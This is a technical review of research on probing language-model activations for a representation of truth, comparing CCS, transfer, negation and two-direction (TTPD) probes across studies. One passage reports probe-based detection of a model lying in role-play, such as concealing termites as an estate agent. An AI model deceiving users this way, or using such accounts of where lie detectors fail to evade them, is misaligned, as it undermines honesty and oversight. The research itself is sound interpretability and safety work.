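Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrong answers in the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. The probes also transferred between unrelated tasks, which they took to suggest that models may represent truth independently of the task. They argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a model are likely to share.

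Levinstein and Herrmann then tried CCS on LLaMA 30b, with simple statements and their negations. The probes satisfied both terms of the CCS loss almost perfectly, with total losses of 0.003 to 0.013 in the three layers reported, but their accuracy was between 0.50 and 0.57. The probes in layers 56 and 60 gave affirmative sentences an average score of at least 0.97 and negated ones an average of at most 0.04, although about half of each were true, so they had learned which sentence contained the negation. The layer 52 probe reached a low loss in some other way, and its accuracy was 0.50.

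The subtraction in step 3 should have prevented this, and it does for linear probes. Once both groups of activations average zero, any weighted sum of their coordinates also averages zero, so a linear probe cannot score one group higher than the other on average. But these probes were small neural networks, which can detect differences besides the average. In the published version, Levinstein and Herrmann specify that the subtraction failed for the neural networks, and they credit Daniel Filan with pointing out that linear probes could not separate affirmative from negated sentences.

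The linear probes did no better, however. *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a short version of the paper, reports accuracies of 53% to 56% for linear probes, with losses of 0.002 to 0.004. Low loss may have been too easy to achieve. The datasets provided fewer than 1,200 pairs and each activation contains several thousand numbers, so a linear probe could probably have divided the pairs in almost any balanced way.

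### Why coherence does not single out truth

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no amount of engineering would fix the basic problem. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$ that it might have, such as being commonly believed,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1.$$

The second term is the probability that "$x$ is true and has $P$" is false, so the two must add up to 1. A probe that gave each affirmative sentence the first probability and its negation the second would therefore satisfy the consistency term perfectly without tracking truth.

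This example is less natural than it looks, because the probe has to treat a sentence and its negation differently. If it used the rule "true and commonly believed" for both, it would give "4,817 + 2,936 = 7,753" a score of 0 because hardly anyone believes it, and the negation a score of 0 because the negation is false. The scores would add up to 0, and the consistency term would impose its maximum penalty of 1. To avoid this, the probe would need a second rule for negated sentences, which counts them as true if they deny something that is not commonly believed.

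The conclusion still holds, however, because other alternatives to truth pass the test with a single rule. For instance, truth in an imaginary world where Chicago is in Canada satisfies both terms of the CCS loss exactly.

Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions. For a feature $h(q)$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, the probe outputs $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1 - h(q)$. These scores always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. A probe that tracks whether a question has an even number of letters therefore has the same loss as one that tracks the answer.

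The proof does not show that CCS will learn such a feature in practice, or that a linear probe could express it. To find out, they added a random word, either "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts about film reviews and trained CCS on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance, and a substantial number of them predicted the random word perfectly. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. (Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only have been checking whether Alice's word matched the answer.)

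They take this to mean that unsupervised methods find whatever is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that although step 3 removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

In all of these experiments, a probe trained with labels still worked well. So when CCS scored at chance on the film reviews, the activations still contained the sentiment, and CCS had picked out something else. This is a clear case of a probe failing to find information that the model has, although the sentiment of a review is much simpler than what a model believes.

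### What Levinstein and Herrmann conclude

Even an accurate probe might not be reading a model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he believes his own bad predictions and buys stocks based on them. Similarly, a probe is trained to turn a model's activations into correct answers, whether or not the model uses those activations that way.

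They conclude that neither method found a representation of truth in LLaMA 30b, and that both would probably fail even if language models have beliefs. They do not conclude that models have no beliefs, or no single representation of them. They write that whether models have beliefs is "largely an empirical question".

They also reject some critics' argument that a language model cannot track truth because it only predicts the next token. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about which firms will do well, and tracking truth might similarly help a model predict text. It also might not, since some environments do not reward accurate beliefs. They suggest testing probes on statements about chance. If a prompt describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, a probe that measures the model's confidence should give about 0.4 to "The ball drawn is purple".

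Levinstein and Herrmann argue that labels and coherence are too weak to distinguish truth from rival properties. If they are right, probes could fail whether or not the model had a single belief representation, so their paper gives little support to the argument that failed probes show it has none.

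## The stronger claim: different tasks, different notions of truth

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded only that two probing methods had failed. Orgad et al. and Azizian et al. later made a stronger claim, that language models represent truth in several different ways. They inferred this from probes that were trained on one task and performed poorly on others.

### Transfer no better than the model's own confidence

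Orgad and colleagues gave four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions from ten datasets, whose tasks included answering trivia, solving maths problems, judging the sentiment of film reviews and working out whom a pronoun referred to. The models answered freely, and the researchers labelled each answer right or wrong, usually by matching it against a reference answer. They then trained a linear probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine.

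Most transfer scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of transfer, because scores that count reversals as successes cannot fall below 0.5 even for a useless probe. It is more informative to compare the probes with a baseline that needs no probe. When a language model chooses its next token, it gives each candidate a raw score, or logit, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to be chosen. The baseline scores an answer by the lowest logit among the tokens of the answer itself, so one low logit is enough to give the whole answer a low score. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the AUROCs of this baseline and of probes trained on the same task were as follows.

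| Task | Lowest logit | Probe trained on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Maths problems | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Pronouns | 0.53 | 0.92 |

Probes trained on one task rarely beat the baseline on another. The exceptions were mostly pairs of similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have "skill-specific" mechanisms for truthfulness, "each corresponding to different notions of truth".

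The comparison with logits doesn't establish this. If a model had a single belief representation and used it to choose its answers, its confidence in those answers would carry much of the same information. A transferred probe that had found the representation might then only match the logit baseline. The result does show that a transferred probe adds little in practice, since anyone could read the logits instead. But the transferred probes might instead be picking up the model's uncertainty about the next word, which depends partly on how many ways there are to phrase an answer.

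### Seven tasks, nearly orthogonal probes

Azizian and colleagues ran a similar experiment on seven datasets, mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and used another language model to judge the answers. Probes trained on any one of three sets of general-knowledge questions transferred to the other two, but probes trained on biology questions or maths word problems largely did not transfer to other datasets.

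Azizian and colleagues then looked for a geometric explanation. The cosine similarity between most pairs of probes was below 0.5, although it exceeded 0.7 for two of the general-knowledge sets. Pairs with a higher cosine tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. They call the low-cosine pairs nearly orthogonal, which is too strong for many values below 0.5. This model's activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large almost always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05, so a cosine of 0.3 would be much more overlap than chance.

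They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. These performed as well as the originals, but most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of the coordinates they used. This low overlap is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because when several coordinates carry similar information, sparse training tends to keep some and drop the rest. If coordinates 10 and 900 rise and fall together, one probe may use coordinate 10 and another coordinate 900, even though both rely on the same signal.

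A plot of the activations showed that most tasks form separate clusters, and that right and wrong answers differ little compared with how much the tasks differ. This too is compatible with a shared direction, because the same direction can separate right from wrong answers within each cluster even when the clusters are far apart.

The most direct evidence comes from attempts to make probes transfer between tasks. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on a seventh, where its AUROC was well below that of a probe trained on the seventh task. A weighted sum of the six tasks' individual probes also fell short, even though they fitted the weights on the seventh task. They then trained a system of 16 small neural networks, with another component that learned which networks to use for each input. It did no better on the seventh task than a linear probe trained on the same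 six, even when they chose its settings using results from the seventh. A single linear probe came close to the probes trained separately on each task only when its training data included all seven tasks.

Ordinary probes were unreliable on tasks left out of training, where they accepted 52% of right answers on average but also 34% of wrong ones. With a stricter method of setting the threshold, they accepted only 9% of wrong answers, but also only 24% of right ones.

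Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have "multiple geometries of truth" that are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent". But seven tasks are too few to show that the geometries are irreconcilable. Four of the tasks ask about general topics and two are arithmetic, so training a probe on six of them provides little variety for learning which part of its signal applies only to certain kinds of question. A probe trained on a wider range of datasets might generalize better.

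### What the angles add

Ying and colleagues reply that the correlation of 0.59 was only moderate because the ordinary cosine is a poor measure. In their data from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the cosine was near zero for most pairs of domains, whether or not the probes transferred, so nearly orthogonal probes can transfer almost perfectly. For example, a probe trained on definitions ("A triangle has three sides") reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, while one trained on the model's sycophantic answers reached 0.60 on definitions.

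The covariance-weighted cosine, by contrast, accounted for nearly all the variance in their transfer scores. It is easy to see why once the measure is written in terms of scores. A linear probe gives an activation $h$ the score $s = w \cdot h + b$. Over test data with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the scores of two probes satisfy

$$\operatorname{Cov}(s_A, s_B) = w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(s_A) = w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A.$$

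Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the scores, and this is exactly the covariance-weighted cosine:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(s_A)}\,\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(s_B)}} = \operatorname{Corr}(s_A, s_B).$$

Suppose that probe B comes from the test domain and separates true from false statements well there. If probe A's scores correlate closely with B's, A will separate the same statements well too. For probes fitted by linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction with the largest gap between the two groups relative to their spread, the connection is even tighter. Let $\delta$ be the average activation of the true test statements minus that of the false ones. Linear discriminant analysis on the test data makes $w_B$ proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and substituting this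 gives

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{(w_A \cdot \delta)\,/\,\mathrm{sd}(s_A)}{(w_B \cdot \delta)\,/\,\mathrm{sd}(s_B)}.$$

The numerator is the gap between A's average scores on true and false statements, divided by the spread of A's scores. The denominator is the same quantity for B. The weighted cosine is therefore the share of B's separation that A achieves.

This also explains why the relationship is close to a straight line, a question Ying and colleagues leave to future work. If B has an AUROC of 0.98 and the scores of true and false statements follow normal curves of equal width, A's AUROC is about 0.74 when the correlation is 0.5, 0.5 when it is 0, and about 0.26 when it is −0.5. Ying and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis in their simulations, where the weighted cosine accounted for at least 95% of the variance in transfer. Their main experiments used logistic regression,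 which may give a slightly different direction.

So the angles between probes add little to the argument for several notions of truth. Probes can have low ordinary cosines and still transfer excellently, and low weighted cosines are another way of expressing poor transfer. Azizian and colleagues treat low similarity between probes as the cause of the drop in performance, but the version of similarity that closely tracks performance is nearly a description of performance.

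A high weighted cosine does not show a shared code either. If the true sentences in a dataset are also the more familiar ones, a probe for truth and a probe for familiarity will give highly correlated scores. The reply removes the geometric evidence for separate codes but does not explain why the probes fail to transfer.

### Right answers and believed answers

Both groups' labels record whether the model's answer was correct. Correctness depends on the world as well as on the model, so even a perfect reading of the model's beliefs would predict the labels imperfectly.

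Suppose a model has one belief representation, which records its confidence in any statement the same way in every domain. The model answers 1,000 trivia questions, half with high confidence and half with low confidence. It gets 80% of the high-confidence answers right and 40% of the low-confidence ones. A probe that read the representation perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.71 for correctness, because 100 high-confidence answers are wrong and 200 low-confidence answers are right.

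A probe trained on correctness will do better than 0.71 if the activations contain other clues. The model may make more mistakes in trivia when the question is about an obscure person, and in arithmetic when the numbers are large. The pronoun dataset, Winobias, tests for gender stereotypes, so a useful clue might be whether the pronoun goes against the stereotype for an occupation. Each probe would learn the clues for its own task. Those clues would be useless or misleading on another task, so transfer would be poor even if the model had a single belief representation.

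Some of Orgad and colleagues' results fit this account. The transferred probes did about as well as the model's confidence, as one would expect if confidence carried over between tasks and the other clues did not. Orgad and colleagues also had each model answer every trivia question 30 times and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. Probes could identify the questions that produced more than ten different answers, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 across the four models. They were much worse at identifying questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67. The errors that look most like false beliefs were therefore the hardest to detect from the activations, as one would expect if a model represents its false beliefs in the same way as its true ones.

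Another experiment by Orgad and colleagues shows that clues about the question cannot fully explain the probe's success. They used a probe to choose among the 30 answers to the same question. The person in the question is equally obscure for all 30, so that clue cannot favour any one answer. Yet choosing by the probe raised accuracy on some groups of trivia questions by 30 to 40 percentage points. The gains were large even where Mistral-7b-instruct mostly gave one wrong answer and only occasionally the right one. In these cases the probe detected something about the answer itself that went against the model's usual choice.

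That could be a truth signal specific to trivia, or a general one that the probe had mixed with trivia-specific clues. Orgad and colleagues trained and tested these probes on the same task, so the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

The objection therefore seriously weakens the argument that failed transfer shows several notions of truth, because a model with only one notion could produce much the same failures. It does not show that such models have only one, and it does not affect the practical finding that a detector of wrong answers trained on one task is unreliable on others.

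### When the statements get harder

One way around the problem is to label statements that someone else has written, as Poulis and colleagues do. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is one of those in which Azizian and colleagues found maths and general knowledge far apart. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and applied it to statements about cities, negated statements about cities and pairs of city statements joined by "and". At layer 25, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.96 over the three, so none can have been below 0.88.

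So one decoding rule, with the same sign, works for simple arithmetic and simple geography in this model. Text probability is unlikely to explain this, because negated statements break the usual link between probability and truth. The comparison with Azizian and colleagues is loose, since they used word problems and probed the model at the end of its own answers. Still, the result suggests that the choice of labels and tasks accounts for part of the isolation they found.

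Transfer got worse as the statements became harder. The model can judge "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" without counting, by checking that both cities are in France. A probe trained on plain city statements transferred well to sentences like this, but poorly to lists of five cities, some of them outside the named country. Even the probe trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on the five-city lists, when 0.82 was attainable.

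Poulis and colleagues then varied the length of the list. The best attainable score fell from about 1 to about 0.8 once the list had three cities, and hardly fell further with four or five. This suggests that the difficulty lies in counting and not simply in sentence length, although they could not rule out a general effect of length.

A probe could read truth from the five-city statements, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the model could do the task and that the two-city probe failed for another reason. That makes this failure a better candidate than most for a case where the model represents truth differently across tasks. But the two-city probe could also have missed a weak signal. The truth direction accounts for 17% of the variance in the activations for plain city statements but about 1% for five-city statements, where a single other direction accounts for 43%.

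If a probe pointed ten degrees away from the truth direction, towards this dominant one, the variance in its scores on five-city statements would come slightly more from the dominant direction (43% × sin² 10° ≈ 1.3%) than from the truth direction (1.1% × cos² 10° ≈ 1.1%). On plain city statements, an equal tilt towards their own dominant direction would hardly matter, because that direction would contribute about 0.9%, against 16.5% from the truth direction. A probe could thus point close to a shared truth direction, do very well on easy statements, and fail on hard ones. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

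Harder sums are a different case, because under one of the prompts even a probe trained on three-operation sums did little better than chance. The model may simply not have worked out whether "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" is true by the time it reached the end of the line. Someone who glanced at the equation without doing the arithmetic would have no view about it either, and nobody would conclude that she had a special notion of truth for long sums. (The model might also hold its verdict in a form that a linear probe cannot read.)

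Testing whether the models could judge such sums when asked would help separate these possibilities, but Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' outputs. They also tested only models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may do better on the same sums.

### When the wording gets stranger

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, point out that a probe's failure on new data doesn't show how widely the model itself can apply its knowledge. They avoid the question of transfer by training a new probe on each altered version of their statements and testing it on statements altered in the same way. The alterations include typos, stray punctuation, machine translation into French and Spanish, and the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have").

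For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the new probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, but AUROC declined as the text became less predictable to the model. Translation lowered it more than the effect on predictability would suggest. Most of the ten models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, showed some decline. The decline was steepest in the largest model, while the smaller of two Gemma models showed almost none on these statements. Haller and colleagues conclude that models distinguish true from false statements by "superficial resemblance to their training data".

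These results concern whether probes can detect truth at all, so they cannot show that the model represents truth differently in clean and corrupted text. The most extreme alteration inserted a punctuation mark every five characters, and a model that could no longer tell which city a sentence was about would have no judgement of its truth to represent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers fit this explanation. When Haller and colleagues asked it whether each altered statement was correct, its answers deteriorated even faster than the probes did.

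They also found that the decline was just as steep on exam questions the model could answer. This is weaker evidence of fragile knowledge than it seems, because the model had answered the clean questions, and Haller and colleagues did not check whether it could still answer the corrupted ones. They also chose each probe's layer using clean text. If corrupted text takes more layers to decipher, some of the apparent loss may come from reading the activations too early.

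Negation was the exception, because new probes trained on negated statements did as well as those trained on the originals. Haller and colleagues take this to mean that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found were due to the trained probes, not the model's representations. The result shows that the model's activations contain information about whether negated statements are true. But training a new probe can produce a different direction, so the result doesn't show whether a single direction would work for both affirmative and negated statements.

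## The first reply: separating truth from negation

A probe can fail on a new domain even when the model represents truth there in partly the same way as in the domain the probe was trained on. Suppose the average true activation differs from the average false one by $g + s_A$ in domain A and by $g + s_B$ in domain B, where $g$ is the shared component and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are domain-specific. Let $g$ have length 1, let $s_A$ and $s_B$ each have length 2 and be orthogonal to $g$, and let the activations for individual statements scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction.

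A difference-of-means probe trained on A points along $g + s_A$. If we scale it to length 1, the gap between its average scores for true and false statements in any domain is the part of that domain's true-false difference that lies along the probe. The scores of a random true statement and a random false one differ by this gap on average, with a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2}$, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{0.5\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

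where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

| Probe | Tested on | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g + s_A$ | A | 2.24 | 0.999 |
| $g + s_A$ | B, with $s_B$ at right angles to $s_A$ | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $g + s_A$ | B, with $s_B$ opposite to $s_A$ | −1.34 | 0.03 |
| $g$ alone | A or B | 1 | 0.92 |

The probe trained on A does poorly on B in one case and ranks almost everything in B backwards in the other, even though the shared component is fully present in both domains. If the angle between $s_A$ and $s_B$ is about 104 degrees, the probe scores 0.5 on B, no better than chance. A probe along $g$ would work in both domains, but training on A alone would not produce it, because $g + s_A$ does better on A.

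Negation is a good place to check whether real models have a shared component, because adding "not" to a set of statements creates a second domain with the same subject matter and the opposite labels.

### Truth and close association

In LLaMA-2-13B, the truth directions for city statements and their negations are opposed in early layers but line up later. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because the model represents both truth and something like close association, which holds between Beijing and China but not between Beijing and Canada.

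Word association is correlated with truth in plain statements, but negation reverses the correlation. "Beijing is not in China", for example, combines closely associated words and is false. If association causes much more variation in the activations than truth does, the direction from false to true for negated statements will be opposite to the direction for plain ones. If truth causes much more, the two directions will be the same, and if both matter, they may be roughly at right angles.

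Text probability behaves much like association. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, and the log probability of the text correlates with truth at −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for those about Spanish vocabulary. But truth probes must detect more than text probability. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text, using text that made no factual claims, and these probes did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth diverge.

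If this explanation is right, training probes on plain and negated statements together should help, because association no longer separates true from false in the combined data. Adding negated city statements did improve average accuracy on other datasets, but mostly because the probes got better at negated Spanish vocabulary, which also contains the word "not". Adding "smaller than" comparisons to "larger than" comparisons also improved the average, and this result is more informative because the other datasets look nothing like comparisons between numbers.

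### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into an explicit model of the activations. They took statements on six topics (the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary, chemical symbols, classes of animals, the home countries of inventors and assorted scientific facts) and negated each one. They then recorded the activation of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct at layer 12 over the final token. Their model approximates the activation for statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

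$$\hat{h}_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the dataset's average activation, $\tau_{ij}$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones.

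| Statement | True? | Shift from the dataset average | True without "not"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | $t_G + t_P$ | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | $-t_G - t_P$ | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | $t_G - t_P$ | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | $-t_G + t_P$ | Yes |

The sign of $t_P$ in the third column always matches the last column. We can therefore describe $t_P$ without supposing that the model has a second notion of truth, by saying that it tracks whether the sentence would be true if the "not" were deleted. For statements about cities, this is almost the same property as close association.

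Bürger and colleagues estimated $t_G$ and $t_P$ by ordinary least squares, which minimizes the total squared distance between the real activations and their approximations. They used equally many statements from each dataset so that no topic would dominate. With balanced data, half the difference between the mean activations for true and false affirmative statements estimates $t_G + t_P$, and the same calculation for negated statements estimates $t_G - t_P$. Half the sum of these two estimates gives $t_G$, and half their difference gives $t_P$.

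A probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore points along $t_G + t_P$, but the truth direction for negated statements is $t_G - t_P$. This is the opposed case in the first table, with $t_G$ as the shared component. This mismatch could explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than chance on negated facts.

Along $t_G$, true statements separated from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 when affirmative and negated statements were pooled. Bürger and colleagues also fitted $t_G$ and $t_P$ on five topics and tested them on the sixth. The AUROC for $t_G$ was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements, while for $t_P$ it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

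Bürger and colleagues then tested how many directions are needed to represent truth. For each dataset, they subtracted the overall average activation, then averaged the activations for true and false statements separately. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to these averages. For affirmative statements, a single component accounted for about 60% of the variance. When they included negated statements, two components together accounted for more than 60%, and these were closely aligned with $t_G$ and $t_P$ (cosines of 0.98 and 0.97). Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no third large component. They found the same two-dimensional pattern in five other models, including Gemma-2-27B-Instruct.

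These percentages leave out most of what is in the activations, because the two components account for only about 10% of the variance in the original data. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false city statements, but it no longer worked on other topics. The activations therefore also contain components specific to cities, which a probe trained only on cities will pick up.

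Their lie detector, called TTPD, projects an activation onto $t_G$ and onto a separate direction that encodes whether the statement is affirmative or negated, because the two kinds need slightly different thresholds. On topics left out of training, it reached 93.9% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression, 92.2% for difference of means and 84.8% for CCS. All four methods were trained on both affirmative and negated statements, and with such training data an ordinary probe does about as well as TTPD on new topics. This is expected for difference of means, because with equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, $t_P$ cancels out of the average, leaving $2t_G$.

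The gaps between the probes were larger when the model lied in role-play, for example as an estate agent concealing termites. TTPD correctly classified 94% of the clear lies and honest replies, compared with 91% for difference of means and 79% for logistic regression. But the model mostly lied when the scenario gave it a reason to, so a probe that detected only the incentive could also have scored well. Only six replies were honest despite an incentive to lie, and TTPD averaged 82% on those.

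### What the algebra guarantees

A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one exist for any pair of true-false differences. Let $a$ be the difference for affirmative statements and $b$ the difference for negated ones, and define

$$t_G = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad t_P = \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

(In the model above, labels run from −1 to +1, so its vectors are half as long, which makes no difference here.) Then $a = t_G + t_P$ and $b = t_G - t_P$ for any $a$ and $b$. If $a$ separated true statements from false ones and $b$ separated plural nouns from singular ones, their average, $t_G$, would be a "general direction" for truth and grammatical number.

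Such an average can also classify very well. Suppose a model had two unrelated codes at right angles, one for truth in affirmative sentences and one for truth in negated sentences, each with the same length, $\sqrt{5}$, and the same noise as in the first example. Then $t_G$ would have an AUROC of 0.99 on both kinds of statement, while $t_P$ would have 0.99 on affirmative statements and 0.01 on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues report this pattern, so the pattern alone does not show that the model has a shared code.

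The relative lengths of the two vectors are more informative. Multiplying out the definitions gives

$$a \cdot b = (t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2.$$

If $t_P$ is longer, $a \cdot b$ is negative, and a difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements will rank negated ones backwards. If $t_G$ is longer, the probe will transfer to negated statements with the right sign. If they are equally long, $a$ and $b$ are at right angles, and the probe will do no better than chance on negated statements. So if the model encoded the truth of affirmative and negated sentences separately, $t_G$ and $t_P$ would be equally long.

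Showing that $t_G$ is a variable the model shares across affirmative and negated statements requires results that the algebra does not guarantee. The success on new topics is one such result, since it rules out a separate code for each topic. But the model could still have one code for affirmative statements and another for negated ones, because the average of the two would also work on new topics.

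Comparisons between numbers provide a better test. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separate along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. The model apparently doesn't treat "larger than" and "smaller than" as an affirmative sentence and its negation. If it had two unrelated codes, one for each polarity, the comparisons would have to use both equally for the effect along $t_P$ to cancel. A shared code that negation modifies is a simpler explanation. TTPD, whose training data contained no comparisons, correctly classified 98% of the "larger than" statements and 99% of the "smaller than" statements.

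Adding negated statements to the training data also made a probe better at classifying statements joined by "and" or "or", which is further evidence against the two-code view. These statements contain no "not", so on that view they should use the affirmative code, and the added data should have made the probe worse at classifying them.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, tested the method on claims much further from its training data. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents that gave different accounts of why people use AI assistants, for example to help others or to exploit them. They fitted a truth direction on the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary and their negations, and applied it unchanged to the copies. In each copy, the claims from its own documents lay further towards "true" along this direction than the rival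 claims did.

The direction therefore followed what each copy had learned, so this experiment comes closer to testing belief than a test on settled facts does. Training also made the claims more familiar to each copy. But a direction that tracked familiarity should respond similarly to a claim and its negation, whereas Kumar and colleagues report that the effect was robust to negation.

### From the bare claim to the whole sentence

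Poulis and colleagues measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and $t_G$ for only about 10%. If the differences $a$ and $b$ are equally long, the cosine between them is about −0.58, close to the −0.6 in the first table's opposed case. The AUROC in that case is 0.03, consistent with the near-total reversal of Poulis and colleagues' city probe on negated statements in the early layers.

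At layer 12, the two directions accounted for about 0.33 each. Bürger and colleagues used the same layer in the closely related LLaMA3-8B, so the geometry they described is close to that of two codes at right angles. By layer 16, $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$, whose share was shrinking. In the middle layers, the probe trained only on city statements without negation also ranked negated ones correctly.

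This shift is the best evidence for a shared variable, because $t_G$ and $t_P$ would still meet their definitions if $a$ and $b$ had stayed at right angles in every layer.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. They also describe the early probes as capturing mainly the polarity of the sentence, which does not seem quite right. A direction that recorded only whether a sentence contained "not" would give "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" the same score, but the early probes separate such pairs almost perfectly. The results better fit the explanation that, given "Paris is not in France", the model has computed whether Paris is in France but has not yet applied the "not".

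If so, the reversal in early layers is not evidence of a second notion of truth. Any system that judges "Paris is not in France" by first checking whether Paris is in France has to compute the answer to that question before it can judge the full sentence. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot distinguish the two answers, because they are always the same when the sentence has no "not".

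The way researchers usually choose a layer makes this problem easy to miss. Bürger and colleagues picked the layer where, across several datasets, true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. This separation is computed within each dataset and doesn't measure whether the direction is the same across datasets, so a layer can score highly even if the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements are at right angles.

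Truth probes may transfer better to other kinds of statements when trained on a later layer. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained probes on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on 14 datasets of other kinds, including miscellaneous facts and statements with "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on these datasets was highest at layer 16, two layers later than for simple statements.

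### Weaker models and weaker probes

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the failures on negation come from inconsistency in the models rather than from poor probes. They also argue that simple probes find a consistent truth direction when a model has one. To test this, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about a topic and applied them to the negations of those statements.

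| Model | Topics, out of six, with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base version | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct version | 6 |

More capable models did better, and the choice of probe hardly mattered from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. The signal also came from the model's trained weights rather than from the probes themselves. When Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, the AUROC of probes trained and tested on statements about animals fell from 1 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

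However, a score of 0.51 counts as a success in this table, and Bao and colleagues tested each model at only one layer, chosen by the same measure of separation. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12 in the base version and layer 13 in the instruct version, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. Where they are equally strong, the algebra implies transfer near chance, with some topics above 0.5 and some below, so a result of four out of six is not surprising. The same model might have passed on more topics a few layers later. The comparison therefore does not separate whether a model ever forms a consistent truth direction from whether it has done so by the layer tested.

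The 7-billion-parameter model may be a different case. It clearly separated true from false statements at some layer only for Spanish vocabulary, so a probe may have had little signal to transfer on the other topics.

Bao and colleagues left TTPD out of their comparison, partly because they expected a probe that allows for polarity to offer no advantage in capable models. That expectation holds better for some models than others. In Gemma-2-9B, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* found that TTPD's accuracy on the new kinds of statement was steady from layer 21 onwards, while the accuracy of logistic regression fluctuated between layers.

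Probes trained on simple statements, both affirmative and negated, can also work on questions and answers. Bao and colleagues applied such probes to Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. These probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. This may be because the labels on simple statements match what the model takes to be true, whereas the model often doesn't know the correct answers to hard exam questions.

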